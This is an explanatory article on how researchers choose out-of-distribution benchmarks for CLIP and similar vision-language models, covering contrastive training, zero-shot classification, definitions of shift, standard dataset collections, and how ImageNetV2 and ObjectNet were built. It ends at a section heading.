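# Choosing Out-of-Distribution Benchmarks to Test the Robustness of CLIP and Similar Vision-Language Models

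## How CLIP classifies images and what "out of distribution" means for it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet and can sort new images into whatever categories a user types in, without further training. CLIP is the best-known contrastive vision-language model. Such models use one network to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for text, and training makes the vectors of a matching image and caption similar. Researchers test how well these models handle unfamiliar images by running them on "out of distribution" (OOD) datasets, whose images differ systematically from the training images.

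The label "out of distribution" was easy to apply to the classifiers that came before CLIP, because most of them learned from one public dataset, ImageNet. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) recounts how ImageNet's makers took images from the web, many from the photo site Flickr, and sorted them under nouns from the lexical database WordNet. The usual version, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) documents, has 1,000 classes and 1,431,167 labeled images, over a million of them for training. A classifier trained only on those images had seen hardly any sketches, so sketches tested it on something new. OpenAI has kept CLIP's training images private, and they are so numerous and varied that nobody can assume a given style is missing. Much of the disagreement about CLIP's robustness is about which distribution the test images fall outside.

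### How CLIP learns to match images with text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes two networks trained together from scratch. The image encoder is either a ResNet (an older, convolutional design) or a Vision Transformer. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A final linear layer in each network maps its output into a shared space, where image and text vectors have the same number of dimensions. CLIP compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

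CLIP is trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For each batch, it computes the similarity of every image with every caption, over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. The training objective is to match each image to its caption in the batch and each caption to its image. The loss is the average of the errors in the two directions, and reducing it raises the similarity of real pairs and lowers that of the others. This method is called "contrastive" training, and it does not use a list of categories.

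The team first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognize ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order. Replacing word prediction with the matching task made learning another four times more efficient.

Later models have kept the two encoders and varied the objective. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) presents SigLIP, which scores each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its successor raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 79.1% at one of the smaller model sizes. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares CLIP and SigLIP with a method that uses no mismatched pairs. The three objectives performed nearly equally on zero-shot tests when trained on about 12 million pairs, but the contrastive models, CLIP and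 SigLIP, did better when trained on a larger set.

### Zero-shot classification

Zero-shot classification means classifying a dataset's images without training on any of them. CLIP does it by reusing the matching task. The user supplies the class names, and the text encoder turns each into a vector. The image encoder turns the image into a vector too. CLIP takes the cosine similarity between the image and every class, multiplies these by a scaling factor, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

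p(class i) = exp(100 · sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(100 · sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the image and class i. Training adjusts the scaling factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

Suppose the classes are dog, fox and cat, and a photograph has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 with them. Scaling by 100 gives 28, 25 and 22. The exponentials of these numbers are in the ratio 1 to 0.05 to 0.0025, so the softmax gives about 95% for dog, 5% for fox and 0.2% for cat. Without the scaling, each class would get about a third. The percentages depend only on the gaps between the similarities, so 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12 would produce the same percentages even though the image would match every class less well.

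The wording of the class names affects CLIP's accuracy. A bare word can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has two classes called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine. Single words are also rare as captions, so a bare class name is a little unlike the text CLIP learned from. The usual remedy is a prompt template, a sentence with a slot for the name, such as "A photo of a {label}." In tests by Radford and colleagues, that template raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5. They also wrote templates for particular datasets, such as "a satellite photo of a {label}." for satellite images.

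Some templates describe images other than photographs. The ImageNet list in *Perception Encoder* (2025), a more recent model of this type, includes "a sketch of a {c}", "a drawing of a {c}" and "a tattoo of a {c}", where {c} is the class name. A class vector averaged over such a list represents the object in many media, which presumably helps when the test images are not photographs.

With these aids, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images. CLIP's result is not zero-shot in the strictest sense, though, because Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked scores on full validation sets while developing it. They did not train the model on those images, but the scores informed its design.

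### What can shift

Statisticians treat a labeled dataset as a sample from a joint distribution of images X and labels Y. P(X) describes how often each image appears, and P(Y|X) describes which label goes with a given image. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) calls test data in-distribution when both match the training data. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, the training photographs might show dogs on grass while the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, and the right label is still "dog". In semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes, typically because new classes appear, as when a classifier trained on dogs and cats is given a photograph of a fox.

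Definitions of semantic shift vary. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines it as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels, while *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires that the training and test labels have no class in common. For CLIP, it is more useful to distinguish three situations by what the person running the test has changed.

Under **covariate shift**, the classes stay the same but the images look different. Test sets for it use some or all of ImageNet's classes with other images. Natural shifts use unmodified images from another source, such as sketches or newly taken photographs. Synthetic shifts alter existing images, for instance by adding blur or changing the contrast. Techniques that help classifiers with synthetic shifts have often failed to help consistently with natural ones. Researchers commonly report a model's effective robustness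 on these test sets, meaning its accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts.

A transfer dataset gives CLIP a different task with new classes, such as aircraft models, textures, or types of land seen from a satellite. CLIP receives the new class names at test time, so it can attempt the task, but a low score may be due to unfamiliar images, names that are rare in captions, or distinctions that are too fine. Scores vary widely between datasets. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) introduced CoCoOp, a method that replaces the hand-written template with one learned from a few labeled images. With a template learned on ImageNet, CLIP classified 94% of the images correctly on Caltech101, a set of general objects, and 23% on FGVCAircraft, a set of aircraft models.

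**Images that belong to no listed class.** CLIP should give these images no label, and the task of flagging them is called OOD detection. The softmax cannot do this on its own because its outputs sum to 100% whatever the image shows. For example, if "fox" were missing from the earlier list, CLIP would label a photo of a fox "dog" with 95% probability if the similarities were 0.25 for dog and 0.22 for cat.

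The distinction between a shifted test set and a transfer dataset is not always clear. Radford and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark of images in ten everyday classes. They note that SVHN measures a recognizable task, transcribing street numbers in Google Street View images. They find it unclear what real task CIFAR-10 measures, but its images clearly come from TinyImages, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the internet. They conclude that zero-shot accuracy on datasets like CIFAR-10 reflects robustness to distribution shift more than learning a task.

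The argument works well for CIFAR-10, because any large set of captions must cover classes like cats and airplanes, and the unusual part is the low resolution. It doesn't extend to every transfer dataset. The task in PatchCamelyon is to detect tumors in slides of lymph node tissue. Both the task and the look of the images may be new to CLIP, and Radford and colleagues doubt that a zero-shot score means much there. So CIFAR-10 may belong with the tests of covariate shift even though it has its own label list, and one can't tell this from the label list alone.

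### In-distribution relative to what?

All these definitions compare test data with training data, and CLIP has more than one candidate for the second role.

Taken literally, the "distribution" is the pre-training data, the image-caption pairs the model first learned from. Radford and colleagues use this sense when they write that CLIP generalizes poorly to data that is "truly out-of-distribution for it". Their example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, on which CLIP scored only 88%. A search of the pre-training data found almost no similar images. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts* (2026) also uses the term only for concepts absent from the pre-training data. This is the most meaningful standard and the hardest to apply. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAION-C* that blur and image noise were sound OOD tests for models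 trained on ImageNet, but web-scale training sets already contain many blurred and noisy images.

Most robustness studies use ImageNet as a reference dataset. They measure accuracy on ImageNet and on a shifted test set, and treat the difference as the effect of the shift. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's training set, so ImageNet is not strictly "in-distribution" for it. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) calls the term imprecise for this reason and uses "reference" and "shifted" distributions instead. These terms are better, but the older ones remain common.

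The third candidate is the dataset used to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further after pre-training. Once CLIP has been fine-tuned on ImageNet, ImageNet is training data, and testing the model on other images measures whether the fine-tuning carries over to them.

ImageNet-Sketch shows how much these readings can differ. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced it as an out-of-domain test for models trained on ImageNet. It contains 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, from Google searches for "sketch of" and the class name. It is out of distribution relative to ImageNet, and the best CLIP model's accuracy falls from 76.2% on ImageNet to 60.2% on the sketches.

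CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-caption pairs used by groups other than OpenAI, have seen many drawings, so ImageNet-Sketch is at least partly in-distribution for them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined a deduplicated version of the collection and found that at least 7.9% of its images, some 16 million, were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other non-photographic depictions. The same strict count gave 0.4% for ImageNet's training set. Outsiders can't run this count on the training data for OpenAI's own model, though it would be surprising if 400 million web images held few drawings.

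When a model is fine-tuned on ImageNet, ImageNet-Sketch is out of distribution again, but the score now measures the effect of the fine-tuning. That effect depends on how much the model learned from ImageNet. In the CoCoOp experiments, learning only the prompt, from 16 images per class, raised accuracy on the sketches from 46.15% to 48.75%. Fitting a new classifier on the whole training set, with a larger CLIP model, raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered accuracy on the sketches from 60.2% to 57.4%. For a model fine-tuned on sketches, ImageNet-Sketch would be in-distribution.

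In OOD detection, the convention is that an image is OOD for CLIP if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed, whatever the pre-training data contained (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*). If the list is ImageNet's 1,000 classes, every correctly labeled image in ImageNet-Sketch is in-distribution.

So CLIP's 60% accuracy on sketches counts as out-of-distribution performance relative to ImageNet, but it is very little evidence that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that existing benchmarks may overestimate CLIP's robustness because web-scale training data contains the test domains. It proposes testing on 33 datasets, each with a score for how far out of distribution it is.

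Lin and colleagues argue that for models with an open vocabulary the boundary between in and out of distribution "becomes ill-defined", and that asking whether a category appeared in training is the wrong test. They count an object as OOD if a model is unlikely to have learned a firm link between it and its name, because the object is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form. They find such objects using the scores of several contrastive models, followed by a human check. This avoids inspecting private training data, but because CLIP-type models help choose the images, a low score for CLIP on them partly reflects how they were selected.

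## The dataset collections that CLIP studies use

Researchers who test CLIP usually reuse a whole collection of datasets from an earlier paper, along with that paper's decisions about which datasets to include and which one to treat as in-distribution. Several of the common collections are based on the datasets OpenAI used to test CLIP in 2021, most of which were already years old.

### CLIP's 27 datasets

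Radford and colleagues began with 12 datasets that Simon Kornblith and colleagues had used in 2019 to study how well ImageNet classifiers transfer to other tasks. They are Food101, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Birdsnap (bird species), SUN397 (scenes), Stanford Cars, FGVCAircraft, Pascal VOC 2007 (everyday objects), the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), Oxford Pets, Caltech101 and Flowers102. Using an existing list made it harder to suspect OpenAI of picking tests to suit its model. But Radford and colleagues noted that the list could be seen as favoring tasks that overlap with ImageNet. It included no tests of reading text, recognizing actions or facial expressions, or working out where a photograph was taken.

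The CLIP team added 15 more datasets. Thirteen already existed: ImageNet, STL-10 (objects), MNIST (handwritten digits), EuroSAT and RESISC45 (land seen from above), GTSRB (German traffic signs), KITTI (distance to the nearest car), PatchCamelyon (tumors in tissue slides), CLEVR (counting objects in computer-generated scenes), FER2013 (facial expressions), UCF101 and Kinetics700 (actions), and Hateful Memes. The team built the other two, Country211 and Rendered SST2. In Country211, the model has to name which of 211 countries a photograph comes from. In Rendered SST2, it has to judge whether a sentence from a film review, shown as black text on a white background, is positive or negative.

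The main comparison on this collection used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on each dataset's own images with the model's image vectors as input. The best CLIP model beat the best earlier model by an average of 2.6 percentage points on the 12 borrowed datasets and by 5 points on all 27. The extra datasets fill real gaps, but OpenAI picked them while developing CLIP, which probably explains part of the wider lead. Radford and colleagues call the collection "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP", and they suggest building a new benchmark specifically for zero-shot transfer.

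The CLIP team also had to adapt the older datasets it reused. Most of them identify classes by number and list the names in a separate file, often with little thought for how the names read. Flowers102 and GTSRB seemed to come with no names. The team reduced each video in UCF101 and Kinetics700 to its middle frame. The 27-dataset average mixes several measures, including plain accuracy, accuracy averaged over classes and, for Hateful Memes, the area under a ROC curve. The number of datasets also depends on the analysis: 27 for the linear probes, 36 for the effect of prompt templates, and 35 for the search for test images in the training data.

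Radford and colleagues tested robustness to distribution shift using ImageNet as the reference dataset and seven natural shifts that Rohan Taori and colleagues had studied in 2020: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, and two sets of video frames, Youtube-BB and ImageNet-Vid. They did not present the 27 datasets as a test of this kind, but later papers often combine datasets from both lists and call the whole mixture a test of distribution shift.

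### The prompt-learning collection

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced CoOp, the predecessor of CoCoOp. CoOp uses the same learned prompt for every image, whereas CoCoOp adjusts the prompt to each image. The paper tested CoOp on 11 of CLIP's datasets: ImageNet, Caltech101, Oxford Pets, Stanford Cars, Flowers102, Food101, FGVCAircraft, SUN397, DTD, EuroSAT and UCF101. Eight of these come from Kornblith's list.

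These 11 datasets cover objects, scenes, actions, textures and satellite images, and the CoOp paper describes them as "a comprehensive benchmark". In the same year, Radford and colleagues called the larger collection haphazard. They also named six specialized tasks on which zero-shot CLIP was weak, and the 11 datasets include only one of these, EuroSAT. The other five are RESISC45, PatchCamelyon, CLEVR, GTSRB and KITTI.

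CoOp learns a prompt on ImageNet and tests its robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. It uses these four because their class names are compatible with ImageNet's, so the prompt carries over without changes. Youtube-BB and ImageNet-Vid, by contrast, use broader categories than ImageNet.

In 2022, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* arranged the same 15 datasets into three tests, which later prompt-learning papers have repeated:

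- Learn a prompt on half of a dataset's classes and test it on the other half.
- Learn a prompt on ImageNet and test it on the ten other datasets.
- Learn a prompt on ImageNet and test it on the four ImageNet variants.

What counts as unfamiliar is different each time: new classes from the same dataset, a new task, or new images of the old classes.

The "base" and "new" classes are not equally hard, so results on this split are easy to misread. Zero-shot CLIP, which learned from neither half, averaged 69.3% on the base classes and 74.2% on the new ones. CoOp scored 82.7% on the base classes and 63.2% on the new ones. Its loss on the new classes is best measured against zero-shot CLIP's score there, a difference of 11 points. CoCoOp scored 71.7% on the new classes, recovering most of that loss but still doing worse than zero-shot CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP had some help, though, because OpenAI had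 tuned its hand-written templates knowing all the test classes.

The training dataset also varies. *CoPL* (2023) used the same 11 datasets but learned its prompt on Caltech101 instead of the usual ImageNet, then tested it on the others.

### VTAB, VTAB+ and DataComp

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) is older than CLIP and follows a clearer principle. Its score represents a model's expected performance over tasks that a human can solve from visual input alone, as *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) assembled 19 such tasks and sorted them into three groups, largely by where the images come from. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which used VTAB to test a large image model, lists the datasets in each group.

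- The natural group contains pictures from ordinary cameras: Caltech101, CIFAR-100, DTD, Flowers102, Oxford Pets, SUN397 and SVHN.
- The specialized group contains pictures from special equipment: EuroSAT, RESISC45, PatchCamelyon and a set of eye scans for diabetic retinopathy.
- The structured group has eight tasks about the layout of a scene, such as counting objects or judging their distance and orientation. Most of the images are computer-generated.

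VTAB was meant to measure how well a model adapts to a new task from a few labeled examples, not to test zero-shot models. Some of its structured tasks, such as predicting how long a trained software agent will take to reach an object, are awkward for CLIP because the answers rarely appear in captions. The prompt-learning collection contains no similar tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* ran 32 models on all of VTAB and found that scores on the structured group correlated with the full score at only about 0.7.

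The 2022 paper *LAION-5B* extended VTAB into VTAB+, a collection of 35 zero-shot tests. LAION, the organization behind LAION-400M, had trained its own CLIP models on public data and needed a broad test to compare them with OpenAI's. VTAB+ combines VTAB's tasks with others from CLIP's collection, as well as ImageNet and several of its shifted versions. An average over VTAB+ therefore mixes transfer to new tasks with robustness on ImageNet's classes.

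DataComp (2023) is a competition in choosing training data. The organizers fix the model and training procedure, entrants choose the image-caption pairs, and the resulting model is evaluated on 38 tests. These include ImageNet, six related test sets for distribution shift, many VTAB tasks, and tests of how well the model matches images with captions. Because the pre-training data differs between entries, no fixed list of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets could be right for all of them.

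### Eight datasets for editing and merging models

Work on combining fine-tuned models has a different standard collection. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) fine-tuned CLIP separately on Stanford Cars, DTD, EuroSAT, GTSRB, MNIST, RESISC45, SUN397 and SVHN. Subtracting the original model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives a "task vector". Adding several task vectors to the original model can give it several skills at once, and subtracting one can remove a skill.

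Seven of the eight datasets are among CLIP's 27, and the eighth, SVHN, is from VTAB's natural group. Four of them (Stanford Cars, DTD, EuroSAT and SUN397) are also in the prompt-learning collection, but their role here is the opposite, because a model merged from the eight fine-tuned models has learned from the training images of all eight datasets. Its scores on them are therefore in-distribution. Experiments on removing a skill use ImageNet as the control, to check that the model has kept the rest of its knowledge.

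### What studies ran in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still draw mostly on these collections. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust CLIP's predictions using the unlabeled test images it receives. It uses 15 datasets, with ImageNet as the reference, and four categories of shift. The "natural shifts" are the usual four ImageNet variants. The "image corruptions" come from ImageNet-C, which applies artificial distortions to ImageNet's photographs. The "label shifts" change the order in which images arrive, so that the classes of successive images are related, and have no dataset of their own. The "fine-grained categorizations" are nine datasets from the prompt-learning collection.

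That name suits cars, aircraft, pets, flowers and food, where the task is to tell similar things apart, but not DTD's textures, EuroSAT's satellite images, SUN397's scenes or UCF101's actions, which are in the same category. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* had described these four correctly in 2022, and VTAB puts DTD and EuroSAT in different groups. The mislabeling matters because the study's main conclusion is that the best method depends on the kind of shift. TPS did best on the natural shifts, averaging 63.0% against 57.2% for zero-shot CLIP. BATCLIP did best on the corruptions, with 30.9% against 25.5%, but hardly improved on zero-shot CLIP on the natural shifts. An average over cars, textures and satellite images could easily hide similar differences between methods.

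*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a model misclassify it. It uses 12 datasets "spanning diverse domains": eight from the prompt-learning collection, plus CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Caltech256. It reserves the term OOD for the four ImageNet variants. The attack is the main difficulty in all these tests. On the 12 datasets, even the weakest attack reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy from 66.5% to 3.4%, and the defense raised it to 58.5%.

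Two of their choices make the averages harder to interpret. They calibrated the strength of the defense on Caltech256, which is also one of the 12 datasets in the average. Their main table for ImageNet and its variants gives only one average for all five, so readers can't tell from it whether the defense works less well on the shifted images.

In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested a way to fine-tune CLIP while keeping its outputs close to those of the original model. In one experiment, they followed a protocol from a 2024 study by Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues. They fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT, an in-distribution dataset covering ten types of land, and tested it on eleven other datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD, GTSRB, RESISC45, STL-10, ImageNet and the four ImageNet variants. ImageNet counts as out of distribution here, although it is the in-distribution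 dataset in the paper's main experiment.

Plain fine-tuning on EuroSAT lowered the accuracy of one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on all eleven datasets. On DTD it fell from 44.4% to 42.6%, a difference of 34 images out of 1,880. The largest fall was on CIFAR-10, from 89.8% to 82.3%. ViT-B/16, which divides images into smaller patches, classified three more DTD images correctly after plain fine-tuning, and its largest fall was on RESISC45, from 66.4% to 58.7%. With the new method, every score was higher than the original model's or within 0.03 points of it.

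These figures measure forgetting, or how much of its earlier ability CLIP loses when trained on satellite images. They would look much the same whether DTD's textures were common or rare in the pre-training data. The texture result is also too small and inconsistent to show that learning about land use harms texture recognition. The peak learning rate (which governs the size of each training step) was 300 times lower than in the paper's ImageNet experiments, and more aggressive fine-tuning might well do more damage.

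Yuan and colleagues present this as a test on entirely different classes, but RESISC45, like EuroSAT, contains overhead images of land, and the two share classes such as forest and river. ViT-B/16's biggest loss was therefore on the dataset most similar to the one it had just been trained on. This surprising result is worth investigating, but readers could easily miss it if all eleven datasets are grouped as "other tasks".

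The same paper also uses WILDS-iWildCam, a dataset of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras that comes with its own in-distribution and out-of-distribution parts. The out-of-distribution pictures come from cameras in places absent from the training set. Zero-shot ViT-B/32 scored 7.5% on the in-distribution part and 12.9% on the out-of-distribution part. After plain fine-tuning, it scored 64.2% and 60.2%. Zero-shot CLIP had not trained on the pictures from either set of places, so the out-of-distribution pictures were just somewhat easier for it. The expected drop appeared only after the model had trained on pictures from one set of cameras.

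The table lists each dataset's role in these collections and studies. "None" means the test has no designated dataset for that role.

| Collection or study | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Purpose | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB | Each task's own training images | None | Adapting to 19 tasks from few labels | 2019 |
| Taori's natural shifts | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, -Sketch, -A, -R, ObjectNet, Youtube-BB, ImageNet-Vid | Robustness of ImageNet classifiers, later of CLIP | 2020 |
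| CLIP's 27 datasets | Each dataset's own training images, for linear probes | None | Comparing CLIP with earlier models | 2021 |
| Prompt learning, ImageNet variants | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, -Sketch, -A, -R | Whether a learned prompt survives a change of images | 2021 |
| Prompt learning, other datasets | ImageNet | Caltech101, Pets, Cars, Flowers102, Food101, Aircraft, SUN397, DTD, EuroSAT, UCF101 | Whether a learned prompt works for other tasks | 2022 |
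| Prompt learning, new classes | Half of each dataset's classes | The other half | Whether a learned prompt works for unseen classes | 2022 |
| VTAB+ | None | None | Comparing open CLIP models on 35 zero-shot tests | 2022 |
| Editing and merging | Cars, DTD, EuroSAT, GTSRB, MNIST, RESISC45, SUN397, SVHN | None (ImageNet is a control) | Adding, combining and removing skills | 2022 |
| DataComp | Depends on the entry's training data | Depends on the entry's training data | Comparing training sets on 38 tests | 2023 |
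| Yuan and colleagues, EuroSAT experiment | EuroSAT | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD, GTSRB, RESISC45, STL-10, ImageNet and four variants | Forgetting after fine-tuning | 2025 |
| Huang and colleagues | ImageNet, as reference | Four ImageNet variants, ImageNet-C, nine "fine-grained" datasets | Adaptation during testing | 2026 |
| Malik and colleagues | ImageNet, as reference | Four ImageNet variants (12 other datasets have no such label) | Defense against attacks | 2026 |

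### What inheritance buys and what it costs

Prompt-learning papers state that their choice of tests follows earlier work. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), which introduced the KgCoOp method, tested on the four ImageNet variants "Similar to CoCoOp and ProGrad". *Generalizable Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) used them "As with CoCoOp and ProGrad", and *MSGCoOp* (2025) did so "Following previous work".

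The benefit is that results from different years can go in one table. *MSGCoOp* reports the same 15 scores, to the second decimal, for CLIP, CoOp and CoCoOp on ImageNet and the four variants as the CoCoOp paper did in 2022. The baseline is also reproducible. Huang and colleagues' 2026 results for zero-shot CLIP are within 0.1 points of the 2022 figures on all five datasets. The long record shows that scores have risen slowly, with the average over the four variants going from 59.9% for CoCoOp in 2022 to 60.1% for KgCoOp in 2023 and 60.4% for *MSGCoOp* in 2025.

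Using the same datasets doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though. Yuan and colleagues report an average of 59.4% on the four variants for zero-shot CLIP, while the prompt-learning papers report 57.2% with the same ViT-B/16 image encoder. The difference is almost four points on ImageNet-R alone. The most likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues averaged many hand-written templates, while the prompt-learning papers used a single one. If so, better templates alone bring CLIP within half a point of CoCoOp, and that gain is larger than the total gain from prompt learning in these tables since 2022.

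Two papers can also use different test images under the same dataset name. Flowers102 has 6,149 test images in CLIP's collection and 2,463 in CoOp's. Caltech101 has 6,085 test images in 102 classes in CLIP's collection but 2,465 in 100 classes in CoOp's, because CoOp uses its own split and drops two categories. Scores from papers that use CLIP's collection may therefore not be comparable with scores from papers that use CoOp's.

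The larger problem is that studies keep using the same datasets after the reasons for choosing them no longer apply. The CoOp paper uses four ImageNet variants because a prompt learned on ImageNet could be applied to them directly. That restriction matters much less for test-time adaptation or a defense against attacks, where the user can supply any dataset's class names. Radford and colleagues had already tested CLIP on ObjectNet with ObjectNet's own class names, which raised accuracy by 2.3 points over using ImageNet's. Yet Huang and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both use the same four variants and leave out ObjectNet.

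Researchers don't readily add newer tests to an established set. The CoOp and CoCoOp papers also report results on DOSCO-2k, a group of seven datasets in which the context around an object changes rather than the style of the picture. The four ImageNet variants don't deliberately include that kind of shift, though it seems at least as relevant to practical use as sketches are. None of the three recent studies in the table includes DOSCO-2k.

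Researchers build new tests when existing ones clearly don't measure what they want to study. For *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP to steer it away from unsafe content, and they made a set of 1,000 closely matched safe and unsafe pairs to check whether the effect held under distribution shift. But to show how safety training can reduce accuracy, they cite an earlier method's 22% drop in zero-shot accuracy on "standard benchmarks". A drop that large is serious, but a single average doesn't show whether the model got worse at recognizing everyday objects, car models or satellite images, which would matter to different users.

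## New photographs of ImageNet's classes

Five of the seven natural shifts in OpenAI's tests of CLIP show ImageNet's classes in new photographs or video frames: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets made from video. The other two, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, also change the medium. If a model does worse on new photographs, the likely causes are subtler than an unfamiliar style and include which images the collectors kept, how an object is turned, what is behind it, and which video frame the model receives.

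### Repeating ImageNet's collection

ImageNetV2 was built to check for overfitting. By 2019, researchers had spent years tuning models against the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so high scores might have been specific to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images, ten per class. They took candidates uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as ImageNet's and showed them in grids of 48 to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it as an example of its class is its selection frequency. The team also measured selection frequencies for original validation images mixed into the grids, then chose new images with similar frequencies.

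Models did 11 to 14 points worse on the new images. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error rate into three parts. Here L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions they come from:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The part L(D′) − L(S′) is sampling error, about one point at most for 10,000 images. The part L(S) − L(D) is overfitting to the old test set. Later models, which are the product of more tuning, gained more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained less if overfitting were the main cause. Across the models, accuracy on the new set was about 1.11 times accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, and the ranking hardly changed. That leaves L(D) − L(D′) as the main cause, meaning that the new images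 came from a slightly harder distribution despite the care taken.

The dataset has two alternative versions, and small differences among the three are enough to change the scores. All three have correct labels and draw on the same Flickr candidates.

| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change from ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
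| Only images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The matched version is the usual one, but a paper that just says "ImageNetV2" leaves room for a 14-point misunderstanding.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was also flawed. They measured the selection frequencies again and corrected for a statistical bias in the procedure. With only about ten workers per image, a measured frequency is a noisy estimate, so choosing images by it tends to let in some whose true frequency is lower. After the correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from images that were harder than their measured frequencies suggested, which makes ImageNetV2 a mild test of distribution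 shift.

### Household objects in unusual positions

Web photographs mostly show things the way people like to photograph them. Chairs stand upright, often next to a table. A classifier can exploit these habits without learning much about chairs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid them in *ObjectNet* by commissioning new photographs instead of collecting existing ones. Nearly 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers took pictures in their own homes. The instructions for each picture gave an object and a random choice of one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. A box on the phone's screen showed the pose. Workers saw no picture of the object, because an example might have led them to look for a typical one. About half the pictures failed the checks, many because workers who didn't own the object had photographed one on a screen. The final dataset has 50,000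 images.

ObjectNet covers 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. Six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet's images of those 113 classes than on ImageNet's. People got about 95% right in a preliminary test.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random rooms, angles and rotations. For one classifier, the gap between the best and worst setting was about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures are probably too high because the team ranked the settings within each class before averaging. A typical class has only about 40 pictures per room, so chance alone would separate the best room from the worst by roughly ten points.

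Their retraining experiment is more convincing. On 11 other datasets, retraining an ImageNet model on eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. On the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 images per class raised it only to 50%. If the difficulty came from something superficial, such as the look of indoor phone photos, the model should have adapted faster.

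ObjectNet can only include things that a worker can safely pick up and turn, so it has none of ImageNet's many animals. However, its images did not exist when OpenAI collected CLIP's training data, so CLIP can't have seen them. Each image has a one-pixel red border that makes copies in later training sets easier to find. Testers remove the border before using the images.

### Photographs that fool a ResNet-50

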